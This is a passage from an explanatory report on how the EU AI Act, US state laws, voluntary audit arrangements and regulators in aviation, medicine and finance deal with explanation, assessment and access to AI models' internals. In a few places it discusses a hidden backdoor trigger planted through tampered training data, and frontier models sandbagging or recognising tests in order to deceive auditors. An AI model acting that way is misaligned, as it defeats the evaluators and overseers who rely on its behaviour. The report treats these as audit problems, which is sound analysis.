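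Article 86 offers better support for a requirement to give reasons. The bank might write to an applicant: "Our system estimated your risk of default at 9.1%. We refuse applications above 8%." This describes the system's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but the applicant could contest only the arithmetic. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge AI decisions effectively, and the letter would fail that test. The word "meaningful" in Article 86 supports BEUC's reading. The phrase "main elements of the decision taken" is more ambiguous, because a bank can say that these were the score and the limit.

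Now suppose the letter does give a reason, the missed payment, but the score depended mostly on postcode. The case for requiring faithful explanations is strongest here, because a bank that names the wrong factor has misstated the main elements of its decision. Article 13 adds some support, since it requires the information in the instructions to be correct. A bank supplies incorrect information if it says its tool shows why the network refused someone when the tool gives only a rough approximation, though it can avoid this by describing the tool as an approximation. The Act therefore seems to discourage false explanations more clearly than it requires true ones.

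Article 14's phrase "correctly interpret" describes how the overseer reads the system's output but sets no standard for any tool used to interpret it.

Even faithful explanations would not necessarily require interpretability. The lender's tool, which varies one input at a time, can check whether postcode affected the score. For a network with 300 inputs, careful experiments of this kind may establish which facts mattered in one case, although interactions between inputs complicate the work. Black-box methods can therefore still meet the Act's explanation requirements, at least for systems like the lender's.

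### Who assesses the system

The European Commission's *Article 43* sets the assessment procedure for high-risk systems by their use, regardless of how opaque the model is. Providers of systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, follow the internal control procedure. The provider checks its own quality management system, documentation and development process against the Act, without the involvement of a notified body.

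The lender's network is in this group, so the lender issues its own declaration instead of receiving a certificate. It also affixes the CE marking to indicate that the network conforms. A bank that buys the loans can conclude from the marking that the lender considers its network compliant, but not whether an independent assessor would agree.

Biometric systems, listed in point 1 of Annex III, follow a different rule. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, the Commission's common specifications can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body. It must use a notified body if it applied only part of a standard, or if neither standards nor specifications exist. A company that sells face recognition would therefore need a notified body if the duties began before the standards were ready. Once the Commission cites suitable standards in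 the Official Journal, the company can apply them in full and use internal control instead. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a market surveillance authority carries out any assessment that would otherwise require a notified body.

For products under Section A of Annex I, the product law determines the assessment procedure. If an AI-based medical device already needs assessment by a notified body, that body checks the AI Act's requirements in the same assessment. Under the Omnibus text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the assessment also covers the quality management system. Under the same text, a high-risk classification does not by itself require third-party assessment. The manufacturer can still do its own assessment if the product law allows it and the manufacturer has applied standards that also cover the AI requirements.

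Two other changes in the Omnibus could reduce what assessors check. Machinery has moved to Section B of Annex I, and most of the Act does not apply directly to products listed there. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where equivalent product rules can limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15, which include transparency and human oversight.

Article 43 also empowers the Commission to require notified bodies to assess credit scoring systems and the others that providers now assess themselves. The Commission must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

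### When a notified body may examine the model

The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the assessment by a notified body. The body's access widens in steps:

1. It examines the quality management system and the technical documentation.
2. Where relevant, and only as far as its tasks require, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, possibly through a remote connection.
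3. It can demand further evidence or tests from the provider. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body has to run adequate tests of its own.
4. It can obtain access to the trained model and its parameters if this is necessary to assess conformity, if all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and if it gives reasons for its request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

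The assessing body starts without access to the model's internals and gets it only as a last resort, if at all. It has no right to inspect the weights just because they might be informative.

A notified body assessing a face-recognition system that controls entry to a building might learn that someone tampered with the files of a company that supplied training images. It suspects a hidden trigger, such as a pattern on spectacle frames that makes the system accept any wearer as an employee. Ten thousand ordinary test images reveal nothing, but the body can't rule out a trigger because it can't try every possible pattern. The Act's cybersecurity requirement covers manipulated training data, so the body could argue that it needs access to the model to assess conformity.

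The notified body would have a reasonable case for access to the parameters, but only because it had found grounds for suspicion outside the model. If a trigger were carefully hidden and had no suspicious history, the body would have no grounds to cite in its request. The provider may also ask what the body intends to do with the parameters. Annex VII does not prescribe a method, and a body without staff who can analyse a network might gain little from the access.

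If the system conforms, the body issues a certificate for the technical documentation. It can refuse the certificate if the available evidence does not show conformity, which gives the provider a reason to offer more access than the annex requires. After certification, the body carries out periodic audits, in which it may test the system again, and it must assess changes that could affect compliance.

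None of these steps takes place for the lender's network, because internal control involves no notified body. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act after a system is released, can request a high-risk system's source code under a similar last-resort rule.

### The standards still being written

Phrases such as "sufficiently transparent" can be interpreted in many ways, and harmonised standards are supposed to specify what they require. CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, are writing these standards in a joint committee. Draft European standards have the prefix "prEN".

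The committee has split prEN 18229, a framework for trustworthy AI, into separate parts on logging, transparency and human oversight. The German standards institute, DIN, published the oversight draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August, with comments due by 7 October 2026. The committee still has to address the comments and finish the text, which would become a harmonised standard only once the Commission cites it.

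The draft's structure follows Article 14 closely. According to the contents list from DIN, clause 5.6 is titled "Interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools" and is about a page long. One part covers support for the people who oversee the system, and the other covers training material for them. Other clauses cover testing for automation bias and the functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. A provider might test for automation bias by giving loan officers some deliberately wrong scores and counting how many they accept.

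None of the draft's headings mentions a model's internals or the faithfulness of explanations. Interpretation appears as something staff do with support and training, which fits the less demanding readings of the Act. An annex will show companies which of the Act's requirements each clause of the standard is meant to cover. The transparency part will matter more for Article 13, and it would be the natural place to specify when an explanation feature is "applicable".

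Two standards projects cover logging, which improves auditability but not interpretability. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in AI systems generally, and it sets out common capabilities and a model for organising the recorded information. The logging part of prEN 18229 covers what a high-risk system needs to record under the Act. In the lender's case, the international standard would help engineers structure an entry with the time, model version, inputs and score, while the European one would cover which events the lender has to log to meet its legal duty.

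CEN and CENELEC are also writing prEN 18286, a standard on quality management systems for the purposes of the Act, and put a draft out for public enquiry in October 2025. Europe has already adopted a similar standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but it leaves much to the company's own choice. Article 17 of the Act instead requires a quality management system that keeps each high-risk system compliant with the law, including procedures for testing, data management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents.

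The face-recognition company could hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still lack the procedure the Act requires for reporting a serious incident to an authority. It could not fix this by leaving incident reporting out of its statement of applicability. The Omnibus lets smaller providers scale their management systems to their size, but under the Future of Life Institute's text they must still respect the rigour and level of protection the Act requires. prEN 18286 is meant to give companies and notified bodies a standard built around those legal duties. It could make a provider's procedures for meeting Articles 13 and 14 easier to audit, but a duty to analyse the model's internals would have to come from elsewhere, because Article 17 contains none.

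## Do audits of frontier AI developers reach the model's internals?

Audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, rarely reach the model's internals. The most detailed proposal for such audits gives auditors full access only at the third of four levels, and its authors do not think that level is feasible yet. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, but these will check whether a developer complies with the law. The European Commission can demand access to a model for its own evaluations. In October 2026 Anthropic gave an outside evaluator access similar to an employee's, although press reports differ on whether this includes the model's architecture.

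### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine a whole company and not only its models. The auditors would verify the company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations could carry out such audits.

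The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

| Level | Duration | Access to the model | Confidence in the conclusion | Use of internals | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with the model's written reasoning and raw output scores | No glaring problems, if the company's statements are true | None specified | Achievable now |
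| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, with all safety measures removable | Based mainly on the auditors' own evidence, if the company is not deceiving them | To investigate sandbagging and similar behaviour | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models | Very likely true, barring sophisticated deception | "Comprehensive interpretability research" | Possibly early 2027, if large investments begin soon |
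| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, with tamper-evident records of what the company runs | Holds even if the company takes every chance to cheat | No further analysis specified | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot help anyone carry out a novel cyberattack, but the auditor worries that the model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test.

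In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor spends three weeks giving the model hacking tasks, with the developer's filters switched on and then off. She also reads its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. She can report that she found no evidence of the capability in three weeks. She might miss a capability that takes unusual skill to draw out, and she has to rely on the developer's account of how it trained the model.

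In an AAL-2 audit, the auditor reruns a sample of the developer's own tests and checks that customers are using the model she tested. She can also use her access to internals to look for sandbagging. The paper doesn't specify which internals she gets or which method she should use. Grey-box access, as the paper defines it, can include "some activation patterns", which would let her train a probe, but a developer could meet the definition by giving her only output probabilities.

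The distinction between the first two levels is also unclear. Brundage and colleagues call the access at AAL-1 black-box, but it includes chains of thought and raw output scores, which their glossary lists as grey-box. A customer who reads "AAL-2" on an audit report therefore can't tell whether the auditor saw any activations.

AAL-3 is the only level at which interpretability research is a named audit method. The auditor could inspect the weights, study what the network computes when it recognises a test, and examine any other system, process or decision in the company. But the uncertainties listed for AAL-3 still include unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as people intend), so an AAL-3 report would not guarantee that the model has no hidden objective.

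AAL-4 mainly addresses deception by the company, which might show auditors one model while secretly running another. Its methods include unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, and chips that produce signed evidence of their identity and configuration. Brundage and colleagues compare this level with the verification of arms-control treaties.

The four levels therefore mostly measure how far the auditor has to trust the company. Trust in the model is a related but separate problem, because an honest developer can hand over every record it has and still not know that its model sandbags. The authors expect auditors eventually to need techniques that rule out sophisticated deception "by human or machine", but they do not define any level by that ability.

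### What the proposal recommends now

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The most advanced developers could be defined, for example, as companies that had a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. Under these recommendations, most developers would face no analysis of their models' internals, and the leading ones would face an unspecified amount.

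Cost is one reason to start at a lower level. The authors estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The upper levels could cost several million dollars a year.

The authors give three technical obstacles to AAL-3 and AAL-4. The auditor has to establish that she has seen everything relevant and notice changes as they happen, and the developer has to protect its secrets while she works. The last obstacle is the most relevant to interpretability. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a developer has good reason not to send them to an outside laboratory.

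Auditors could work around this by using company computers on the developer's premises. Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute have also tested software that lets an evaluator run tests inside protected hardware without either side seeing the other's secrets. So far this has worked only on small models that are not in commercial use. A developer could also use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else. This works for operations that both sides have specified in advance, so it would suit a fixed check, such as running an agreed probe on agreed inputs, better than an open-ended search for a circuit that nobody has described yet.

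The authors also list six research priorities for making the upper levels feasible, including ways to prove how a company used its computing power and to detect changes in a model. Interpretability is not among them, although AAL-3 depends on it. The list is not exhaustive, but it suggests that the authors worried more about giving auditors secure access than about what auditors would do with the weights.

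In January 2026, practice fell well short of this. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluators rarely if ever received access to training data, model internals or even basic documentation of training. In the deepest pilots they knew of, evaluators tested through an interface and received versions of a model with fewer safeguards, some chains of thought, a few non-public documents and one staff interview.

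Access to a model's internals would not be enough for certification. According to the paper, no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI, so an auditor who found a suspicious circuit would have no agreed basis for failing the developer.

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk when training a model took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

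Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate such a model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The article does not require an independent audit or mention interpretability. A provider could argue that behavioural tests are enough, at least while they remain the state of the art.

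Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which providers can choose to sign and use to show that they comply. The Code calls for independent external evaluators as well as the provider's own tests. A provider can go without external evaluators if its model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

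Evaluators should have appropriate access under the Code, but it sets no fixed level. A provider might offer an evaluator unlimited queries to a version of its model without filters. That may well be appropriate for testing hacking skill, but an evaluator looking for sandbagging could argue that she also needs the model's activations. The provider could reply that the model's chains of thought are sufficient, and the Code does not clearly settle who is right.

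The Commission has stronger powers, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has requested are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can also request access through a programming interface or other suitable technical means, including source code, and fine a provider that refuses.

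Article 92 does not name weights or activations, and source code does not include them, since it contains the instructions for training and running a network but not what the network has learned. However, "other suitable technical means" is broad enough to cover weights if the Commission can explain why it needs them. The Commission also does not have to exhaust all other reasonable means first, unlike a notified body seeking to examine a high-risk system's trained model.

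This power to investigate gives the Commission the clearest legal route to a frontier model's internals of any arrangement covered here. But the Commission doesn't have to use it on every model, and an investigation doesn't give the provider a certificate that customers could rely on.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The audit requirement in its Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

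The developer hires and pays the auditor, but under the Illinois law the payment cannot depend on the result, and the two may have no other financial interest in each other (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). The auditor also needs technical expertise in frontier AI safety. The law sets requirements for publishing the audit report, so customers should learn something about the result (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

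Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of the developer's compliance with the Illinois Act's obligations, together with an assessment of its internal controls. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit more narrowly, as a check against the Act's requirements for the framework, the document in which a developer publishes how it will handle catastrophic risks. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) does not include interpretability among the topics the framework must address, which are risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and risks from the developer's own use of its models.

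Interpretability can still become part of an audit if a developer puts it in the framework. Suppose one developer promises to test each new model for hacking skill and to probe its activations for signs that it recognises the tests, while a second promises only the tests. If both skip the probe, the auditor can report only the first for breaking a promise. As with ISO/IEC 42001, the company sets the criterion, so a developer that expects an audit has a reason to promise less.

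According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Whether those materials include weights or activations will depend on what the auditor is checking. She might need only the records to confirm that the first developer ran its probe. If she doubts the recorded result and wants to rerun the probe, she has a good argument for access to the activations. Her argument would be weaker at the second developer.

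Skadden reports that auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. If white-box analysis became accepted practice by 2028, auditors could reasonably ask for it more often. But they would still be using it to check compliance with the Act, which would still have no requirement about the model's internals.

### California and New York

Neither California's frontier AI law nor New York's requires independent audits, as Cooley notes in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). California enacted its law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), in September 2025. Since January 2026, it has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they use national and international standards and industry best practice. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper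 (2026) considers the Illinois, California and New York laws very similar in their emphasis on transparency and reporting, except that Illinois also requires audits.

A developer could describe its interpretability work in a framework under either law. But neither law requires an auditor, so neither provides for regular outside checks of that description against the model.

California has since begun to regulate the auditors themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, creates a designation, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which sponsored the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire one of these organisations to release a model.

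A state agency must set the criteria for designation by 1 January 2028. Applicants must describe the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies they propose to use. The text does not mention weights, activations or interpretability, and it gives a designated organisation no right of access to a developer's model. A group that specialises in mechanistic interpretability could propose its methods and be designated, but it would have to negotiate access with each client.

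According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have created a commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems and models, with a minimum tier for legal compliance and an advanced tier for systems well above the minimum. The advanced tier would have suited an optional requirement on interpretability. The enacted law has no tiers, but the agency must convene working groups to help identify standards. Developers have one legal incentive to use these standards, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit against an identified standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

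The second bill, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must meet standards of independence and give the audited company a signed report. The official summary covers the auditor's conduct but not access to models or methods for examining them. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a developer needs to comply with state law, a purpose close to that of the Illinois audit.

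Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects more auditing requirements to follow. California will then have registered auditors available, and those later laws will determine what the audits cover.

Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates frontier models, warns that without deeper access, outsiders may soon be unable to verify claims about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. It says this could hinder the aims of laws including the EU Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Apollo would benefit professionally from deeper access, but its concern fits the wording of these laws, because a developer can comply with all three without letting an outside auditor examine any of the model's activations, unless the Commission asks.

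### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that outside experts, called embedded evaluators, work within AI companies with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI promised a similar arrangement. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

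Anthropic announced the first detailed arrangement on 15 October. Six employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR can say publicly that it disagrees with them.

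The reports conflict on METR's access to the model's architecture, which matters for interpretability. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* states that the architecture is off limits to METR, along with customer data and legally privileged information. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* instead says that Anthropic can redact certain architecture details from METR's publications. On the second account, METR's staff may see the architecture but not publish it.

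The first account would rule out white-box access as Brundage and colleagues define it, which is access to the full activations, weights and architecture. METR might still be able to run probes or other interpretability tools that Anthropic's risk teams already use, because it can be possible to run these tools without seeing the details of the network. Neither account mentions weights or activations. METR has said that its report will describe the limits of its access.

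METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

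Anthropic compared METR to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. Both have daily contact with staff and records, but bank inspectors have a legal right to be there, while METR was chosen by Anthropic and works there under an agreement. Anthropic will also pay the consulting firm Accenture directly as an embedded evaluator, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

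Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed an accord at the White House in late September 2026 that commits them to independent external auditors, though Tom's Guide stresses that this oversight is voluntary. Neither Tom's Guide nor UA.News specifies what the auditors would check or see, so audits might range from a policy review at one company to access to the model's weights at another.

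### The arrangements side by side

| Arrangement | Status | What the outsider checks | Access to the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Proposal, recommended now for all frontier AI | One system, and the company's claims about it | Chains of thought and raw output scores, but no weights or activations |
| AAL-2 | Proposal, near-term goal for the leading developers | Systems and company practices, against policies, law and best practice | Partial, and possibly without activations |
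| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Proposal, not yet feasible | The whole company | Full, with interpretability research from AAL-3 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | No outside audit required; the provider evaluates its own model | Not mentioned |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | The model's systemic risks, with exceptions to the use of outside evaluators | "Appropriate" access, with no fixed level |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Binding, at the Commission's discretion | The model's compliance or its systemic risks | Possible through "suitable technical means"; source code named, weights not |
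| Illinois SB 315 | Binding, audits from 2028 | Compliance with the Act, including the developer's framework | Only where reasonably necessary for that check |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Binding | No outside audit required | No auditor, so no audit access |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary for developers | AI risks, by methods that the auditor proposes | Not mentioned, and no right of access |
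| California AB 1405 | Binding on auditors from 2029 | Sets rules for auditors and no test for models | Not mentioned in the official summary |
| METR at Anthropic | Voluntary agreement | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Employee-level tools; reports conflict on architecture |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Not specified in the press accounts | Not specified in the press accounts |

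## How do aviation, medicine and finance approve models that cannot be fully explained?

Regulators in aviation, medicine and finance let companies use models that nobody can fully explain if there is good evidence of how the model performs at a stated task. The explanation they require depends on who has to act on the output. Pilots and doctors need enough explanation to use the output safely. A borrower who is refused a loan in the United States is entitled to the specific reasons, however well the lender's model performs in tests.

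### Aviation: one explanation for engineers, another for the crew

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and their equipment, but it is still preparing its rules for machine learning. Its main document so far is a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which sets out objectives that applicants can expect to face. EASA does not call the paper definitive guidance, but it can still refer to it in a certification project, so a company that ignores the objectives takes a risk.

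EASA separates two kinds of explainability. "Development and post-ops" explainability is for engineers before a system enters service and for investigators after something has gone wrong. EASA's paper covers it under AI assurance, together with data and training. "Operational" explainability is for the people who use the system in flight or on the ground, and the paper covers it under human factors, together with interface design and error management.

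One of the paper's use cases is a visual landing guidance system. Suppose its network finds the runway in a camera image, and it starts to guide an aircraft towards a parallel taxiway. The engineers would want to know which parts of the image produced the error, perhaps from a heat map that highlights the painted lines. The investigators would want recordings of what the camera saw and what the network returned. The crew, a few hundred feet above the ground, would need a warning that the system may have lost the runway, early enough to abandon the landing. A heat map would not help them, but a "low confidence" light could be enough, even though it would be almost useless to the engineers.

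EASA's demands increase as the system takes on a larger role. Level 1 covers assistance to a human, Level 2 covers teams of humans and AI, and a later Level 3 will cover advanced automation. A pilot can look up a radio frequency that a tool suggests, but when a system shares tasks and decisions with her, she has more need to know what it is doing and why. In slides from November 2025, EASA marked some objectives as applying from Level 1 and others only from Level 2.

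A system's criticality matters separately from its level of authority. A model that schedules corrosion inspections and one that guides landings might both only assist people, but an error in the second leaves much less time for correction. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that it classifies systems by their level of authority and also considers safety impact when adjusting the assurance requirements.

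None of this requires anyone to understand the whole network. The concept paper lists limits to human comprehension among the challenges its guidelines must deal with. Most of the assurance part covers what EASA calls learning assurance, which is evidence that the developer controlled the model's data, training and verification. Learning assurance takes up 38 pages, and development explainability about eight. A further part covers safety risk mitigation. In the landing example, the manufacturer might add a simple monitor that compares the runway the network detects with the aircraft's satellite position and disconnects the guidance if the two disagree.

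Strict approval can also change what companies build. According to EASA, aviation's high safety standards push some applicants towards knowledge-based AI, which reasons from rules and facts written down by people. These applicants are moving towards more readable systems even though no rule requires it.

EASA took its first step towards binding rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The notice proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, in response to the part of the EU AI Act that contains the duties on transparency and human oversight. These include explainability, technical robustness, risk mitigation and oversight. The proposal is generic, but Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*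 reports that a second one, planned for 2026, will apply the framework to the separate fields of aviation. Until both are final, the demand for two kinds of explanation is a strong signal to applicants but not yet law.

### Medicine: clinical evidence first

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most AI-based medical devices before a company can sell them. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance document from January 2025, is the FDA's fullest account of what it wants to see. The FDA still listed it as a draft in July 2026 and has put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, which is for lower-priority documents. Manufacturers don't have to follow the recommendations, but those that depart from them must persuade the agency in some other way that their devices are safe and effective.

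Performance validation is the central part of an application. The manufacturer fixes the study protocol and the pass mark in advance, keeps the test data away from the developers, and compares the device's answers with a reference standard, the best available evidence of each patient's true condition. The test data should generally come from sites that did not supply the training data, and FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also wants results for important subgroups, defined by factors such as age, sex, disease severity and scanner type.

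FDA generally looks at the confidence interval, so a measured rate above the target is not enough on its own. Suppose a device has to find at least 85% of cancers. If it finds 90 out of 100, its measured rate is 90%, but the lower end of the 95% interval is about 83%, so it fails. If it finds 360 out of 400, the measured rate is still 90%, but the lower end is about 87%, so it passes.

FDA also warns that a good result can mislead. It describes two skin-disease detectors that use the same diagnostic model, except that one rejects more photographs as poor quality. If many of the rejected photographs were in fact difficult cases, the stricter device will look more accurate. For example, if it receives 1,000 photographs, rejects 200 and gets 760 of the other 800 right, it scores 95%. FDA's remedy is to count every rejected case as a failure, which lowers the score to 76%.

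FDA also asks the manufacturer for the model's architecture, features, parameters and training methods, in enough detail for a competent practitioner to produce an equivalent model. As with the ISO/IEC transparency taxonomy, this information covers how the model was built but not what it learned. Users get a shorter account in the labelling, which should cover what the output means, the data the developer used, the device's performance across subgroups and its known limits.

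FDA is wary of explanations themselves. It says a simple decision tree is generally easy to follow, while a deep neural network may be impossible to explain completely to a user "even with comprehensive information on its inputs, nodes, and weights". Explanation tools can increase a user's confidence in an output, but FDA cautions that a badly designed one could "significantly mislead users", and it recommends that manufacturers test such tools before including them. Under that recommendation, a manufacturer that adds a heat map to a chest X-ray model should test the map as well as the model. If the map highlights the lung when the network actually relied on a hospital's marker in the corner of the image, the doctor may be worse off than with no map.

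FDA looks at whether people can use the device properly, in place of a full explanation of how it works. A manufacturer might give radiologists a set of outputs, some of them wrong, and record how they interpret each one and what they do next. FDA also notes that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not adequately control it.

A model can change within limits after it is authorised. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (final guidance, current version August 2025) covers plans in which a manufacturer specifies future modifications. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application for each (Mondaq, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A plan might allow retraining on images from a new brand of scanner, provided the new version meets the original pass mark on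 fresh data. That test would check what the device does, without requiring anyone to find out how the network's internals had changed.

### When explanation decides whether a doctor's software needs approval

Explanation has more legal weight for software that advises clinicians. In 2016, Congress exempted such software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions, so it needs no authorisation as a device. The fourth condition is that the software must be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). The first condition excludes any software that analyses a medical image, even if it explains its recommendations (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026).

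A program that recommends a blood thinner and cites the patient's age, his irregular heartbeat and the relevant clinical guideline fits the exemption easily because the doctor can check all three. A network that reads 200 hospital measurements and returns "71% risk of sepsis" is a harder case because the doctor has no obvious way to check the figure.

Even so, what FDA means by "basis" may fall well short of interpretability. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the agency recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and, in plain language, how the developer built and validated the algorithm. This information could be the same for every patient, so it would help a doctor judge whether to trust the tool in general but would not explain why it returned 71% for a particular patient.

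FDA's current final guidance on these conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), replaced a 2022 version on 6 January 2026. The National Law Review reports that, under the fourth condition, FDA now considers how urgent the doctor's decision is and how far the software automates it. This is sensible, because a doctor cannot review a reason she has no time to read. The sepsis network would probably have trouble meeting the fourth condition for this reason, even with a good explanation tool.

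### Finance: the bank's own understanding of its models

US banks have managed the risk of faulty models under supervisory guidance since 2011. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to comply with it. A bank can still face action if poor management of its models leads it to break the law or engage in an unsafe practice.

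The guidance mentions interpretability once, in its discussion of conceptual soundness, which means whether a model's design suits its purpose. For some models, a validator may want to evaluate the theory behind the design. For others, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A bank that uses a neural network for credit could therefore compare the network's predictions with a simpler model's and apply no interpretability method.

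More of the text concerns evidence that banks can gather for any model. Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened, so a bank that predicted a 5% default rate for a group of borrowers would check how many of them defaulted. Monitoring checks whether the model's performance gets worse as customers or markets change. Objective experts with enough influence in the bank to get changes made examine the model critically, a practice the agencies call effective challenge. If a vendor keeps a model's code secret, the bank that buys it is still supposed to understand its design, data and performance.

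The definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. The guidance would probably cover a points table derived from past defaults, but it might not cover one that the lender's staff wrote from experience, which the EU AI Act might not cover either.

Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists several older documents that the agencies withdrew at the same time, including a 1997 bulletin on how examiners should review credit scoring models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, plans to request information on banks' use of AI, according to its notice *Model Risk Management* (2026). For now, supervisors ask rather little about how a credit model works internally.

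### The refused borrower's right to reasons

A separate law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, protects the borrower. It requires a US lender that refuses an application to give the applicant the specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. The April 2026 changes to guidance for supervisors leave this duty in place because guidance cannot override a statute.

Regulation B, which implements the Act, bars a lender from simply writing that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The letter citing a 9.1% risk and an 8% limit, which might have satisfied Article 86 of the EU AI Act, would therefore be unlawful on its own in the United States. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender does not have to explain how or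 why a factor counted against the applicant.

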